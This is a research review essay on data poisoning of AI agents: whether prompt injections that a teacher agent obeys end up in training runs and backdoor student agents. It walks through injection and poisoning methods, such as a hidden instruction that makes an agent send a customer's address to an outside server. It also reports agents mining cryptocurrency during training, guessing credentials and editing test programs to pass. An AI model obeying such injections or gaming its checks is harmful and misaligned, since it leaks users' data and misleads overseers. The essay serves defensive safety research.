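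Clean training might also have the opposite effect. In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter web agent by reinforcement learning in a simulated browser. After one round on clean tasks, with no injections, its completion rate under injection attacks rose from 48.07% to 54.74%. Two more rounds made little difference. But the agent also got better at tasks without an attack, and Hashmi and colleagues didn't count how often it did what the attacker wanted, so a run in which it leaked an address and then filled in the form correctly could count as a success.

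An older benchmark of injection attacks, *InjecAgent* (2024), also found that agents fine-tuned to use tools resisted attacks better than agents that were only prompted to use them, though it tested just two fine-tuned agents. Clean shop and web runs contain no calls that send data to a stranger, so imitating them may make such calls rarer. If so, the untrained student's rate is too high a baseline, and the poisoned runs had a larger effect than the published comparison suggests.

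Direct poisoning gives better evidence of cause, because its trigger contains no instruction. In the shop, the researchers edited runs so that a routine-looking notice appeared in a tool's output and the agent sent the customer's data away immediately afterwards. A model that hasn't trained on such examples wouldn't be expected to react to the notice. With 40 edited runs in the training set, the student never leaked the data, but with 100 it leaked it 97.13% of the time. The rest of the training was nearly the same, so clean agent training can't explain the difference. This makes it very likely that the obeyed injections also contributed to the 100% rate in the shop. On the web, where the untrained model already obeyed 41% of the time, the size of their contribution is much less certain.

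How the agent responds to an injection seems to matter more than whether the injection is there. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built a training set of 3,698 runs, with injections added to about half of the tool outputs. They kept the correct next action in each case and added a written explanation of why it was better than obeying the injection. On AgentDojo, a benchmark covering banking, travel and office tasks, the attack success rate fell from 7.59% to 1.26% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 16.97% to 1.05% for the newer Qwen3-8B.

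This experiment also lacks a student trained only on clean runs. Much of the benefit came from the explanations. When Wang and colleagues left them out and trained a separate attacker model against the Qwen agent, the attacker succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% against the full method. Still, both students saw thousands of injections in training and became less likely to follow them, so exposure to injected text doesn't by itself teach a model to obey it.

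### How many poisoned runs it takes

In the shop, direct poisoning took effect suddenly. Forty poisoned runs among 4,000 had no effect, and 80 gave an attack success rate of only 1.02%, but 100, or 2.5% of the data, gave 97.13%. On the web, it took 225 poisoned steps, or 0.5% of the data, to produce any successful attacks, and 454 steps gave a success rate of 99.1%.

If the shop thresholds held generally, a modest difference in selection could determine whether the student learns the side action. In the worked example with 10,000 runs, selection ratios of 0.5, 1 and 1.5 left about 36, 72 and 107 side actions in a finished dataset of 4,000. Only the third number is above the level at which the shop student learned to leak data.

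But the evidence doesn't establish 100 as a general threshold. Boisvert and colleagues give one result for each dose, so the jump from 1% to 97% after adding 20 runs could reflect a real threshold near 90, or it could partly be luck in a particular training run. They also measured these thresholds only for direct poisoning. Environment poisoning might need fewer examples, since the injection contains an instruction to take the action and the untrained student already complies some of the time. When the researchers argue that screening by guard models would leave enough poisoned runs for the attack to work, they are applying thresholds from direct poisoning to environment poisoning.

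The wording of the trigger also affects how much poisoned data an attack needs. With 5% of the web data poisoned, a trigger of about 100 tokens in ordinary English gave an attack success rate of 98.2%. A trigger of the same length made of random-looking codes gave 8.4%, and only 59.0% even with 25% of the data poisoned. Injections are usually written in ordinary language, so the result for ordinary English is probably more relevant to them.

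Which runs the student sees can matter as much as how many. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) tested pairs of poisoned runs, drawn from a pool of 200 for a simulated shopping site, on a four-billion-parameter agent. Most pairs failed completely, but a few worked, so two datasets with the same number of poisoned runs could have quite different effects. An attacker who supplies the data could look for a pair that works, but someone who only plants text on a web page can't control which runs are combined.

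The poisoned share of the data can be misleading too. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which studied poisoned fine-tuning data outside the agent setting, found that adding clean examples could strengthen the effect of the poisoned ones. The source of the clean examples also mattered. When they came from the same teacher as the poisoned examples, the student misbehaved in up to 74.6% of cases with the trigger present. When they came from the original model, before any fine-tuning, the highest rate was 33.6%. In environment poisoning, one teacher normally produces both the clean and the poisoned runs, so collecting more clean runs from that teacher may not weaken the effect of the poisoned ones.

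### Larger students

Boisvert and colleagues repeated the direct-poisoning experiment with four sizes of Qwen2.5, using 200 poisoned shop runs each time:

| Student's size | Attack success rate | Task success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 47.04% | 33.04% |
| 7 billion | 99.68% | 35.40% |
| 14 billion | 99.70% | 41.27% |
| 32 billion | 99.68% | 52.27% |

The larger students were better at the shop's tasks but no better at avoiding the leak. The smallest student was the hardest to poison. It reached 99.66% only when a quarter of its training data contained the leak. Since 200 runs were too few to poison it reliably, the 100-run figure can't apply to every model.

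All four models belong to one family from 2024, and even the largest is small by current standards. The table shows no sign that larger students are more resistant, but it provides little evidence of how a much more capable model, with more training against injections, would respond to the same data. In the models tested, the backdoor survived further training on clean data and reinforcement learning for task success. The seven-billion-parameter student also leaked data in τ-bench's airline tasks.

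### When the side action ends the task

The leak did not stop the agent from completing its task. In another direct-poisoning test, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to go to an attacker's website when it saw the trigger. When they poisoned 5% of the web data, the agent went to the site 69% of the time and completed only 5% of its tasks.

Given these two figures, redirected runs probably failed almost every time. Web students trained to leak data at the same dose completed about 14% to 16% of their tasks. If the redirected agent had completed 16% of the 31% of tasks where it stayed on the site, and none of the rest, it would have completed about 5% of its tasks overall.

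*Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, distinguishes "truncating" actions from "interleaving" ones. A truncating action destroys something the task depends on, such as the files the agent was meant to repair, so the run can't continue. An interleaving action, such as installing a program in the background, leaves the agent free to finish. Redirection is closer to truncating. An agent could in principle return from the attacker's website, but these agents seldom seem to have recovered.

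The student also learned redirection less reliably than the leak, which reached attack success rates of 91% to 98% at the same dose. One possible reason is that the web agent's standing instructions forbade it to open websites outside a given list but permitted the API call, so the poisoned redirection examples had to override an explicit rule.

These edited examples were not filtered for success before the student trained on them. If a real injection had redirected a teacher, a filter that checked whether the task was completed would have removed nearly all of those runs, and the student might have seen too few to learn anything from them.

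### The cost in task success

Boisvert and colleagues describe poisoned students as matching clean ones on ordinary tasks, which would mean that a developer couldn't spot the problem from a drop in performance. Their shop results for direct poisoning support this only in part. These are the task success rates:

| Student | Clean data | 5% poisoned | 25% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
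| Qwen2.5-3B | 36.8% | 33.0% | 34.5% | 29.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.7% | 35.4% | 36.5% | 39.1% |

Every poisoned student did worse than the clean student of the same size. For the larger model with 5% of the data poisoned, the gap was 6.3 points, but the test was too small to be sure that the difference is real (the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 14 points). If each poisoned run did some damage, one would expect the gap to grow steadily with the share of poisoned data, but it didn't. For the larger model, the gap was smallest when half of the data was poisoned.

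The student from the environment-poisoning experiment showed no such drop in performance. It completed 43.8% of its tasks, compared with 41.7% for the clean student, a difference well within the margin of error.

Even a real loss of six points would be hard for a developer to notice. They would normally compare the new agent with the untrained model, which completed 22.6% of the tasks, and see a large improvement. To find the loss, they would have to train a second student on the same data without the poisoned runs, and a developer who knew which runs those were would already have removed them.

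### Has anyone repeated it?

As of December 2026, no independent group appears to have published a replication of the environment-poisoning experiment. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey from May 2026, covers the threat and treats effective defences as an open problem, but adds no new test. It also describes BadAgent, an earlier attack that supports the direct-poisoning results. In that attack, a small number of poisoned examples planted backdoors in agents for operating systems, web navigation and online shopping.

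The nearest recent result, from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, concerns a much earlier stage of training. Researchers poisoned 0.1% of the general text from which a model first learned. The backdoor survived the training that turned the model into a command-line agent, and the agent ran a malicious command when the trigger appeared. With only 2,500 poisoned documents among 100 billion tokens, a four-billion-parameter agent still ran the command on 1.4% of prompts with the trigger. This supports the general idea that an outsider's text can end up controlling an agent's actions, but the attack didn't require a teacher to obey an injection or a success filter to let the run through. The evidence for those steps still comes from one research team, two benchmarks and two fairly small students.

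## How likely is a real training pipeline to pick up injected runs?

Boisvert and colleagues planted the injections themselves, so their experiment can't show how often a developer would collect injected runs by accident. The risk in a real pipeline depends on how many runs read text that outsiders can write, how common injections are in that text, how often current teachers follow them, and how many of the resulting runs it takes to change a student. Researchers have measured most of these quantities since late 2025, but never in the same pipeline.

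### Where the runs come from

Much agent training happens in sandboxes, such as WebArena's copies of websites or the τ-bench shop. Outsiders can't edit these, so exposure to injections is close to zero unless the sandbox loads something from the internet.

Programming tasks usually start from a copy of a public code repository. The copy doesn't change, so an attacker would have to get text into a file or a bug report before the developer made the copy. An agent with network access can also download packages and read documentation while it works, and Zhang and colleagues left that access on. The measurements below cover web pages, not repositories, so the estimate later in this section leaves out programming tasks.

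Pipelines that collect runs on the live web have the widest exposure to injections. In *Towards Internet-Scale Training for Agents* (2025), which Boisvert and colleagues cite, Trabucco and colleagues had a language model write tasks for about 150,000 live websites. Agents attempted the tasks, and another model judged whether they had succeeded.

Customers' sessions are a fourth possible source. In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it would train on consumers' new chats and coding sessions with the users' permission. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public web data, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models as training data, but does not list customers' sessions separately. These sessions would add emails and private documents that web crawlers cannot reach. But they take place behind the product's own defences, and usually no program checks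 whether the task succeeded, so a developer would need another way to pick out the successful runs.

### How common injections are on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, for nearly 4,000 phrases typical of injections. They reviewed the matches, partly by hand, and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight per million. The true number is higher, because a list of phrases misses disguised and non-English injections, and Common Crawl doesn't include pages behind a login.

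Few of these injections would put a harmful side action into a training set. Khodayari and colleagues confirmed 15,387 injections, some of them on pages from two services that scan internet-connected servers. More than half were requests for garbage, such as random numbers, and only 13 were attempts to extract secrets. About 99% were meant to replace the agent's task with another one. An agent that obeyed would normally fail its original task, so a success filter would discard the run. Also, roughly half of the injections were in HTTP headers, technical fields that a browsing agent doesn't normally read.

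Honeypots, which are traps that website owners set to detect AI visitors, are an exception. Some of them tell the agent to contact an outside address. An agent could do that and still finish its task, so a student trained on the run could learn much the same habit from a defensive trap as from an attack. The researchers found 598 honeypot injections, on only 41 pages.

Injections also cluster. The affected Common Crawl pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), with an average of 42 injections each. If the 150,000 sites that Trabucco and colleagues used had been a random sample, about two would have been affected. Most small collections would therefore contain no injections, while one that included an affected job board might contain the same text hundreds of times. Khodayari and colleagues found lower rates on the 10,000 most popular sites overall, but raised rates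 in some categories, including job listings and shopping.

A backdoor is useful to an attacker only if the cue is on the web when the student is in use, perhaps months after the teacher saw it. Archived copies suggest that injections last, since 66% of the affected pages with a copy from a year earlier already contained an injection then. But this figure covers only pages that had an injection at the time of the crawl, so it misses injections that were removed before it. When the researchers revisited pages in January 2026, about three months after the crawl, roughly a third of the injections in visible or hidden page elements were gone. A student might still encounter the same wording elsewhere, because 54 templates account for 95% of the injections.

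In April 2026, Google reported similar findings from its own search of Common Crawl. It found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and attempts to keep AI agents away. The few injections aimed at stealing data were unsophisticated, and one was apparently a website author's experiment. Google gave no overall rate, but it detected 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. At that pace the number would triple in a year, though a single three-month increase is weak evidence of a trend.

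These rates are all far below the one in the laboratory experiment. In Boisvert and colleagues' web dataset, 2.3% of examples were poisoned, which is nearly 3,000 times the share of Common Crawl pages that contain any injection.

### How often current models obey

Khodayari and colleagues also took 100 of the injections they had found and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. Closed-source models followed the injection in 0.6% of runs, and small open models in 4.2%.

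Models obeyed injections more often when they received only the page's text (3.9% of runs) than when they received a snapshot that kept its structure (1.1%). Hidden text looks like ordinary content once the tags are gone, so a developer whose pipeline converts pages to plain text may collect more runs in which the model obeyed. The actual rates could be higher, because some of the sampled injections were probably in headers or comments that the text-only version left out.

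Purpose-built attacks work much better than the ones people have left on the web. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, and the model's system card reports several tests of it. In one, the security company Gray Swan used 1,804 attacks from public competitions, chosen because they had worked against several models. In the coding and computer-use tests, an automated attacker had trained on the same scenarios used in the tests.

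| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts allowed | Attack success, no injection defences | Attack success, with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | 1 | 0.1% | not reported |
| Gray Swan's collected attacks | 15 | 1.0% | not reported |
| Computer use through the screen | 200 per scenario | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing | 10 per scenario | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 per scenario | 9.26% | 2.05% |
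| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 per scenario | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The first two rows give the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, and the others give the share of all attempts that succeeded. The defences are detectors that inspect what the agent reads and, for browsing, a second check that blocks dangerous actions.

The coding figures don't measure Fable 5.1 alone, because the system passes a request to an older model when a classifier suspects dangerous cyber or biology content. In the test with the stronger attacker, attacks succeeded only on requests that the older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered. Anthropic describes this attacker as much better placed than a real one, who wouldn't know the agent's setup and couldn't keep trying unnoticed. Someone who plants text on a web page without knowing which teacher model will read it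 is in an even weaker position.

The relevant rate for a training pipeline is the share of encounters in which the teacher obeys the injection. If a teacher opens the attacker's page in 15 runs, the attacker gets 15 attempts, but each success adds only one bad example. One success is enough to steal data from a single customer, while changing a student seems to take dozens or more.

OpenAI's models obeyed a few percent of the injections in its own tests. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average attack success rate of 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, October 2026) reports on its successor, and that score would mean that about 2.9% of attacks worked. OpenAI and Anthropic used different attacks, so these figures can't be used to rank their models.

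*FrontierBreach*, from the security vendor PromptArmor, compares models from different companies. It adds attacks to realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio, and checks whether the agent does something harmful, such as leaking data. Its leaderboard is labelled k = 5, which presumably means five attempts at each test, and doesn't name any active defences. Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest attack success rate, at 2.4%, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 4.3%, GPT-6 Astra at 7.6% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 10.0%. Kimi K3.1 Pro was at 50.0% and Grok 4.5 at 91.4%.

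The choice of teacher could therefore matter more than anything else. Kimi K3, which Zhang and colleagues used as the teacher in *Marathoner*, had a rate of 31.4%, about 13 times that of Gemini 4 Carbon. That doesn't mean their dataset contains injected runs, but someone who planted a strong attack where Kimi K3 was collecting data would produce many more bad examples than if the teacher were one of the most resistant models.

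### How many bad examples are enough

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* that an attacker needs roughly the same number of poisoned documents whatever the size of the model and its training data. It was once common to assume that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison because they train on more text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. This total includes some variations in the amount of clean data and three repeats of each setup. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each contained ordinary text, then a trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

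The researchers measured perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable, and counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, yet they worked about equally well in both.

Two further experiments supported the result. In one, Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model, teaching it to switch from English to German at a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen. In the other, they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. Adding more clean data again made little difference. This second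 experiment is the closest of theirs to agent training, because it starts from a finished assistant and uses supervised fine-tuning.

It might take more than 250 injected runs to have the same effect as 250 poisoned documents. The poisoned documents contained about 1,680 tokens on average, of which 400 to 900 were gibberish that the model learned to reproduce. An agent run may be much longer, but the side action is often a single short tool call, and the student doesn't train on the injection's text at all. Producing gibberish is also a cruder behaviour than calling a particular tool with a customer's address.

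Other differences suggest that fewer examples may be enough. An agent that already obeys an injection some of the time has less to learn than a model that has never seen the trigger. Fine-tuning also uses far less data than pretraining, so a few examples may have a larger effect. In the experiments on agent runs, the threshold for direct poisoning in the τ-bench shop was between 80 and 100 runs. That is well below 250, but the two numbers count different things.

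Both sets of experiments also used many examples of the same trigger and behaviour. A real dataset might contain 100 runs in which agents obeyed injections, but one agent might have written random numbers, another praised a product and a third contacted a honeypot. We can't assume that these runs would affect a model as much as 100 examples of the same trigger and behaviour.

### Multiplying the factors

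The estimate is the number of runs multiplied by the share that encounter an injection, the share of those in which the agent obeys it, and the share of those that pass the filter. The low case below assumes that nobody has targeted the developer, and the high case assumes that someone has.

The low case uses 50,000 runs, close to the 53,000 tasks in *Marathoner*. If each run opens 12 pages (the average number of tool calls in NVIDIA's search runs) and eight pages in a million contain an injection, about one run in 10,000 encounters one. The obedience rate is the 0.6% that Khodayari and colleagues measured for closed-source models. The 5% pass rate is an assumption, chosen because nearly all of these injections are written to replace the task.

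For the high case, we assume a million runs, 0.1% of which encounter an injection placed by an attacker. The obedience rate is PromptArmor's figure of 31.4% for Kimi K3. The pass rate is 45%, roughly the success rate of agents that leaked customer details in *DoomArena*'s shop tasks.

| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Runs collected | 50,000 (assumed) | 1,000,000 (assumed) |
| Share that meet an injection | 0.0096% | 0.1% (assumed) |
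| Share of those that obey | 0.6% | 31.4% |
| Share of obedient runs that pass | 5% (assumed) | 45% |
| Poisoned runs kept | 0.0014 | 141 |

In the low case, the teacher would encounter about five injections and almost certainly follow none of them. A developer would have to repeat the whole collection about 700 times to expect one poisoned run. In the high case, the student would train on more than the hundred poisoned runs that were enough in the shop. The two results differ by a factor of nearly 100,000. The largest part of that difference, a factor of 52, comes from how often the teacher follows injections.

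A strong teacher would produce far fewer poisoned runs in the high case. There would be 13 at GPT-6 Sol's rate of about 2.9%, and probably none at Fable 5.1's single-attempt rate of 0.1%. A developer who ran nine tenths of the tasks in closed sandboxes would cut every figure by another factor of ten. Such a developer would pick up very few poisoned runs, especially as the injections now on the web are mostly crude and rarely ask for a useful side action.

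But the attacker can also change some of these numbers. If the injection were on a popular platform that 1% of a million runs visited, GPT-6 Sol's rate would again give about 130 poisoned runs. Khodayari and colleagues traced about a fifth of injections to content that third parties had posted on a site, such as job advertisements, so an attacker doesn't always need to own the site. Larger collections also make the attack easier if the student needs a roughly fixed number of bad examples, because the number of runs that encounter the injection grows in proportion to the collection.

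This last argument depends on whether the number of poisoned runs or their share of the data matters. If 40% of the million runs succeeded, 141 poisoned runs would make up only 0.035% of the dataset, compared with 2.5% for the 100 poisoned runs in the shop experiment. Reaching 2.5% here would take 10,000 poisoned runs, more than there would be even in the high case. The results of Souly and colleagues suggest that the number matters more than the share, including in fine-tuning. Boisvert and colleagues varied the number of poisoned shop runs but kept the dataset at about 4,000, so we can't tell from their experiment which one matters. Repeating it with 40,000 clean runs would help to decide how seriously to take the high case.

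### Has it happened?

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a real case in which an injection passed from a teacher's run into a student's weights. The low case suggests that accidental cases should be rare, so we would expect this if few attackers have tried. The lack of documented cases is only weak evidence that no attacker has succeeded, because to detect a success, a developer would have to test for a cue they don't know about. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers published up to April 2026 and concluded that no benchmark among them evaluates threats that build up across sessions or are stored in a model's weights. That conclusion is a little too strong, since the survey itself includes BackdoorLLM, a benchmark of backdoors in language models, but BackdoorLLM doesn't test for obeyed injections in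 agent runs.

Developers have found agents taking unrequested actions during training without any injection. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a team at Alibaba, describes an incident during the reinforcement learning of an agent called ROME. The agent opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency, though its tasks asked for neither. The team discovered this by tracing unusual traffic from the training servers that a firewall had flagged, not from the agent's scores.

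Anthropic reports a milder case from the training of Claude Fable 5.1, in which no outsider had planted anything. Some computer-use environments accidentally rewarded the model for guessing login credentials, and the model then showed related behaviour in environments outside the training set. Anthropic reviewed all its computer-use environments and removed the affected ones from future training.

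## Does the student learn to obey the injection, or to act without it?

The students in *Malice in Agentland* obeyed the injection almost every time, but the test pages contained the same text that the teacher had read, so the result has several possible explanations. The students might have learned to respond only to that text. They might have become more likely to follow any instruction in a page or a tool's output. Or they might send customers' details away without any cue, in which case the injection on the test page made no difference.

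An agent that obeys only one particular injected text is dangerous only where that text appears. If it follows embedded instructions in general, attackers who had no part in its training can exploit it too. An agent that leaks customer details without any cue also harms customers who never open a planted page, though ordinary testing is more likely to expose it.

A researcher could tell these habits apart by testing the student on pages with the original injection, with a different injection, and with none. Boisvert and colleagues published environment-poisoning results only for the original injection. Their appendix names a second attack measure, which is probably the rate when the trigger is absent, but the tables contain no values for it.

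The student might also have learned to act on harmless-looking text beside the instruction, even without the instruction. The text planted on the web pages included the ordinary passage that had served as the trigger in direct poisoning. A test with only that passage would have shown whether the student had learned to act on it, but the paper reports no such test.

### Loss masking and missing text

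The student is trained to predict only the agent's actions, not the pages the agent read, a practice called loss masking. The injected text still affects what the student learns, because training adjusts the weights that carry information from the page to the next action.

What the student can learn therefore depends on whether the injected text is still in the record. Here is the lamp run again, in two versions:

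| Part of the run | Instruction kept | Instruction removed | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Buy a desk lamp for under 40 dollars | Same | No |
| Action | Open a product page | Same | Yes |
| Observation | Price, description and a hidden instruction to send the address to an outside server | Price and description | No |
| Action | Send the address to the server | Same | Yes |
| Action | Order the lamp | Same | Yes |

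If the injected instruction stays in the training data, it is the best available predictor of the agent's odd request, because the student also sees thousands of other product pages with no such request after them. If the instruction is removed, the student sees an agent read an ordinary page and then send a customer's address to a stranger.

Injected text can drop out of a record in several ways. A developer may strip hidden elements from the pages after collection to save space. (If the elements are stripped before the teacher reads the pages, the teacher has no injection to obey.) The text may also be cut because the run is too long for the student, which could take in at most 16,384 tokens in the shop experiment. Or the software may replace early steps with a summary that includes what the agent did but not why.

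The format of the examples can have the same effect. The shop conversations normally include the injection, but the web agent's prompt contains only the current page and a list of past actions. If a teacher read the hidden notice on one page and obeyed it on the next, the training example would show the action without the notice, unless the next page also contained it.

The worked example with 10,000 runs roughly illustrates the difference. At a selection ratio of 1, the filter kept 4,000 runs. The teacher obeyed the injection in 72 of them, met it and refused in 288, and never met one in 3,640. Suppose the student reproduces these frequencies. If the training data keeps the injected text, the student sends the address in 20% of runs with the injection and in no others. If the text is removed, the student can't tell which runs had an injection, so it sends the address in 1.8% of all runs.

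If injections stay as common as they were during collection, a student trained on the full text and one trained on the cleaned text leak equally often. If the planted pages disappear, the first stops leaking and the second continues. But the second is easier to catch, since someone who checked the outgoing requests in 200 ordinary test tasks would have about a 97% chance of seeing at least one leak. It might never leak if the developer sets the agent to take the most probable action at each step, because an action with a probability of 1.8% would hardly ever be the most probable.

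This is a calculation rather than an experiment with injections, but a related experiment is consistent with it. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's o4-mini was given arithmetic puzzles, and a test program checked its answers. The model could edit the test program, and it sometimes did so when it couldn't find a solution, although nobody had told it to. After filtering for passing runs, about 1.2% of the 15,599 examples contained this cheating. Students fine-tuned on the examples almost never cheated at first, as the frequencies would suggest, and cheated more often only during later reinforcement learning.

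Removing the instruction can leave other cues behind. If all the planted pages belonged to one shop, the student could learn to send addresses away whenever it visits that shop. If cleaning removed the instruction but left a routine-looking notice beside it, the record would look much like the examples used in direct poisoning. Careless cleaning could turn an obvious injection into a backdoor that is much harder to find. No one appears to have tested this with runs from a teacher that obeyed an injection.

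### How exact does the cue have to be?

Boisvert and colleagues tested one kind of generalisation in their direct-poisoning experiments. They trained students on poisoned shop runs, then gave them airline tasks with the same trigger. These are the attack success rates:

| Poisoned share of shop data | 3B student, shop | 3B student, airline | 7B student, shop | 7B student, airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
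| 5% | 47% | 1% | 99.7% | 82% |
| 25% | 99.7% | 37% | 100% | 91% |
| 50% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 98% |

The larger student had mostly learned to act on the trigger wherever it appeared. The smaller one seems to have tied the action to the shop as well, since it leaked in only 37% of airline tasks even at a dose that made it leak in almost every shop task. General ability probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two students completed similar shares of airline tasks at the 5% dose, 13% and 15%. If the pattern continues with size, a more capable student would act on the trigger in more settings, but two sizes of one model family are weak evidence.

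Students learned triggers in ordinary English far more reliably than random-looking codes, and the gap was just as wide when the triggers were five times as long (90.9% against 0.6% at 5% poisoning). If students only memorised strings, the codes should have been easy to learn, because nothing else in the data looks like them. The gap suggests that students learn a cue more readily when it has a meaning they can already represent. A student that relies on meaning might also respond to a paraphrase of the trigger, but Boisvert and colleagues didn't test this.

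Experiments on other kinds of bad training data suggest that a cue can trigger bad behavior even if it only loosely resembles the training data. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. They then asked it general questions unrelated to cooking. The model gave no harmful answers to the standard versions, but 8.7% of its answers were harmful when a question about boredom was set on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, and 4.3% were harmful when a question about making money quickly mentioned the maritime industry.

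The same pattern appeared with computer code. A model trained on 20% insecure code and 80% ordinary chat misbehaved in fewer than 0.4% of its answers to standard questions, but in 22.3% when the prompt asked for answers in a code format. The model had learned from the harmless examples when to behave well, but it still misbehaved in contexts that resembled the insecure code.

Poisoned agent runs also sit among many clean ones, so a student may well learn to take the injected action when it sees anything that resembles the injected page. This is inferred from chat models that learned harmful answers, and it doesn't show that students become more obedient to injections in general. Learning to ignore injections does seem to generalise to some extent, since the students that Wang and colleagues trained to do this also resisted injections on the AgentDojo benchmark. We don't yet know whether obedience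 generalises as easily, but testing students on injections that the teacher never saw would answer that.

### Training on the behaviour without the instruction

The closest evidence on removing text from training data is a case study of reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly). *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites it as a case where removing the explanatory context increased the bad behaviour.

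The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. A system prompt, the instruction placed before the problem, pressed the model to pass the tests even if it had to write special cases for them. The model cheated this way 28% of the time. The researchers sampled ten answers to each problem, kept only those that a judge model rated honest, and read through much of the result to catch the judge's mistakes. This left 146 examples.

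They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on those honest answers without the system prompt. On new problems of the same kind, the model cheated more often than before. Fine-tuning it on the same answers with the system prompt included made it cheat less often.

The reasoning that the model wrote before each answer explains part of the result. Half of the training examples mentioned the test cases in their reasoning, 32% stated an intention to pass the tests, and 20% noted that a test was wrong. Critics argued that this made the result less surprising, because the student was practising thinking about the tests even though it ended with an honest answer. The researchers replied that most of the reasoning looked innocent. In a random sample of ten examples, they judged two to be suspicious and one borderline. They agreed that training on the answers alone would be an informative experiment, but they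 hadn't run it.

The effect also depended on the student. Training on GPT-4o-mini's honest answers with the system prompt removed raised cheating in GPT-4o but lowered it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already cheated often. Still, every model cheated more when the prompt was removed from the training data than when it was kept. Since this difference also appeared in other models, it can't come entirely from hidden patterns that only a model of the same family can pick up.

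A success filter makes the problem worse than in this experiment, because the researchers had removed the cheating from the data, whereas a filter that checks only the order leaves the leaked address in. They also trained on cheating answers without the system prompt, which better matches an obeyed injection whose text has disappeared, and this produced the most cheating. Training on cheating answers with the prompt kept produced only slightly more cheating than training on honest answers without the prompt.

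For injections, this suggests that a record with the instruction deleted is more likely than a complete record to teach the student to act unprompted. It also suggests that a developer who deletes a bad action should check the reasoning around it. The web agent in *Malice in Agentland* writes out its reasoning before each action, so a teacher may well have written why it was about to register its goal, and a student would train on that too. Both points are inferences from a programming experiment in which the instruction came from the system prompt, not a web page.

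### Inoculation prompting

If a missing instruction makes a behaviour generalise more, adding one should make it generalise less. Tan and colleagues call this inoculation prompting. Before fine-tuning, the developer adds a short instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leaves the instruction out when the model is in use.

In the simplest demonstration, GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned on answers to maths questions, all in Spanish and in capital letters. With no added instruction in the training prompts, the model learned both habits. When the training prompts told it to speak Spanish, it later answered in English but still often used capitals. The likely reason is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behaviour less.

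A standard result about training helps to explain this. If we treat the side action as a single choice, the effect of one example on the model's score *z* for that action is

$$\frac{\partial \log p(a)}{\partial z_a} = 1 - p(a)$$

where *p*(*a*) is the probability the model already gives the action. The more likely the action already is, the less the example changes. At the untrained students' rates of 17% and 41%, the push would start at about 0.83 in the shop and 0.59 on the web, compared with almost 1 for an action that the model would never take. As the student learns to obey the text, the push falls towards zero, and little pressure remains to change what it does on other pages.

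An injection that stays in the record may therefore work like an accidental inoculation prompt. Because it explains the side action, it would help confine that action to pages with the injected text. But an injection reaches the agent in a tool's output, while Tan and colleagues put their instructions in the system prompt, and nobody appears to have compared the two placements.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) arrived at the method independently, in a paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, and tested it in four settings. In one, they fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter model entirely on programs that worked only for the test shown. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote correct programs more often after training than before. Prompts that drew out more of the bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection, with correlations between 0.57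 and 0.90. Choosing prompts this way failed on one model that hadn't learned to follow instructions, because no prompt made it cheat.

A developer normally has to know what behaviour to expect before writing an inoculation prompt, which is a serious limitation when the poison comes from an unknown web page. But one of Tan and colleagues' experiments needed less information. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code that followed a trigger and 6,000 examples of secure code without the trigger. An inoculation prompt that mentioned only an unusual token, without naming it or marking the bad examples, largely stopped the trigger from working. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger helped much less. For injected runs, a developer might add a statement during training that the agent follows instructions it finds on web pages, then leave it out when customers use the agent. This is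 a guess, because the evidence comes from code experiments with an unusual token, and an injection may look like an ordinary notice.

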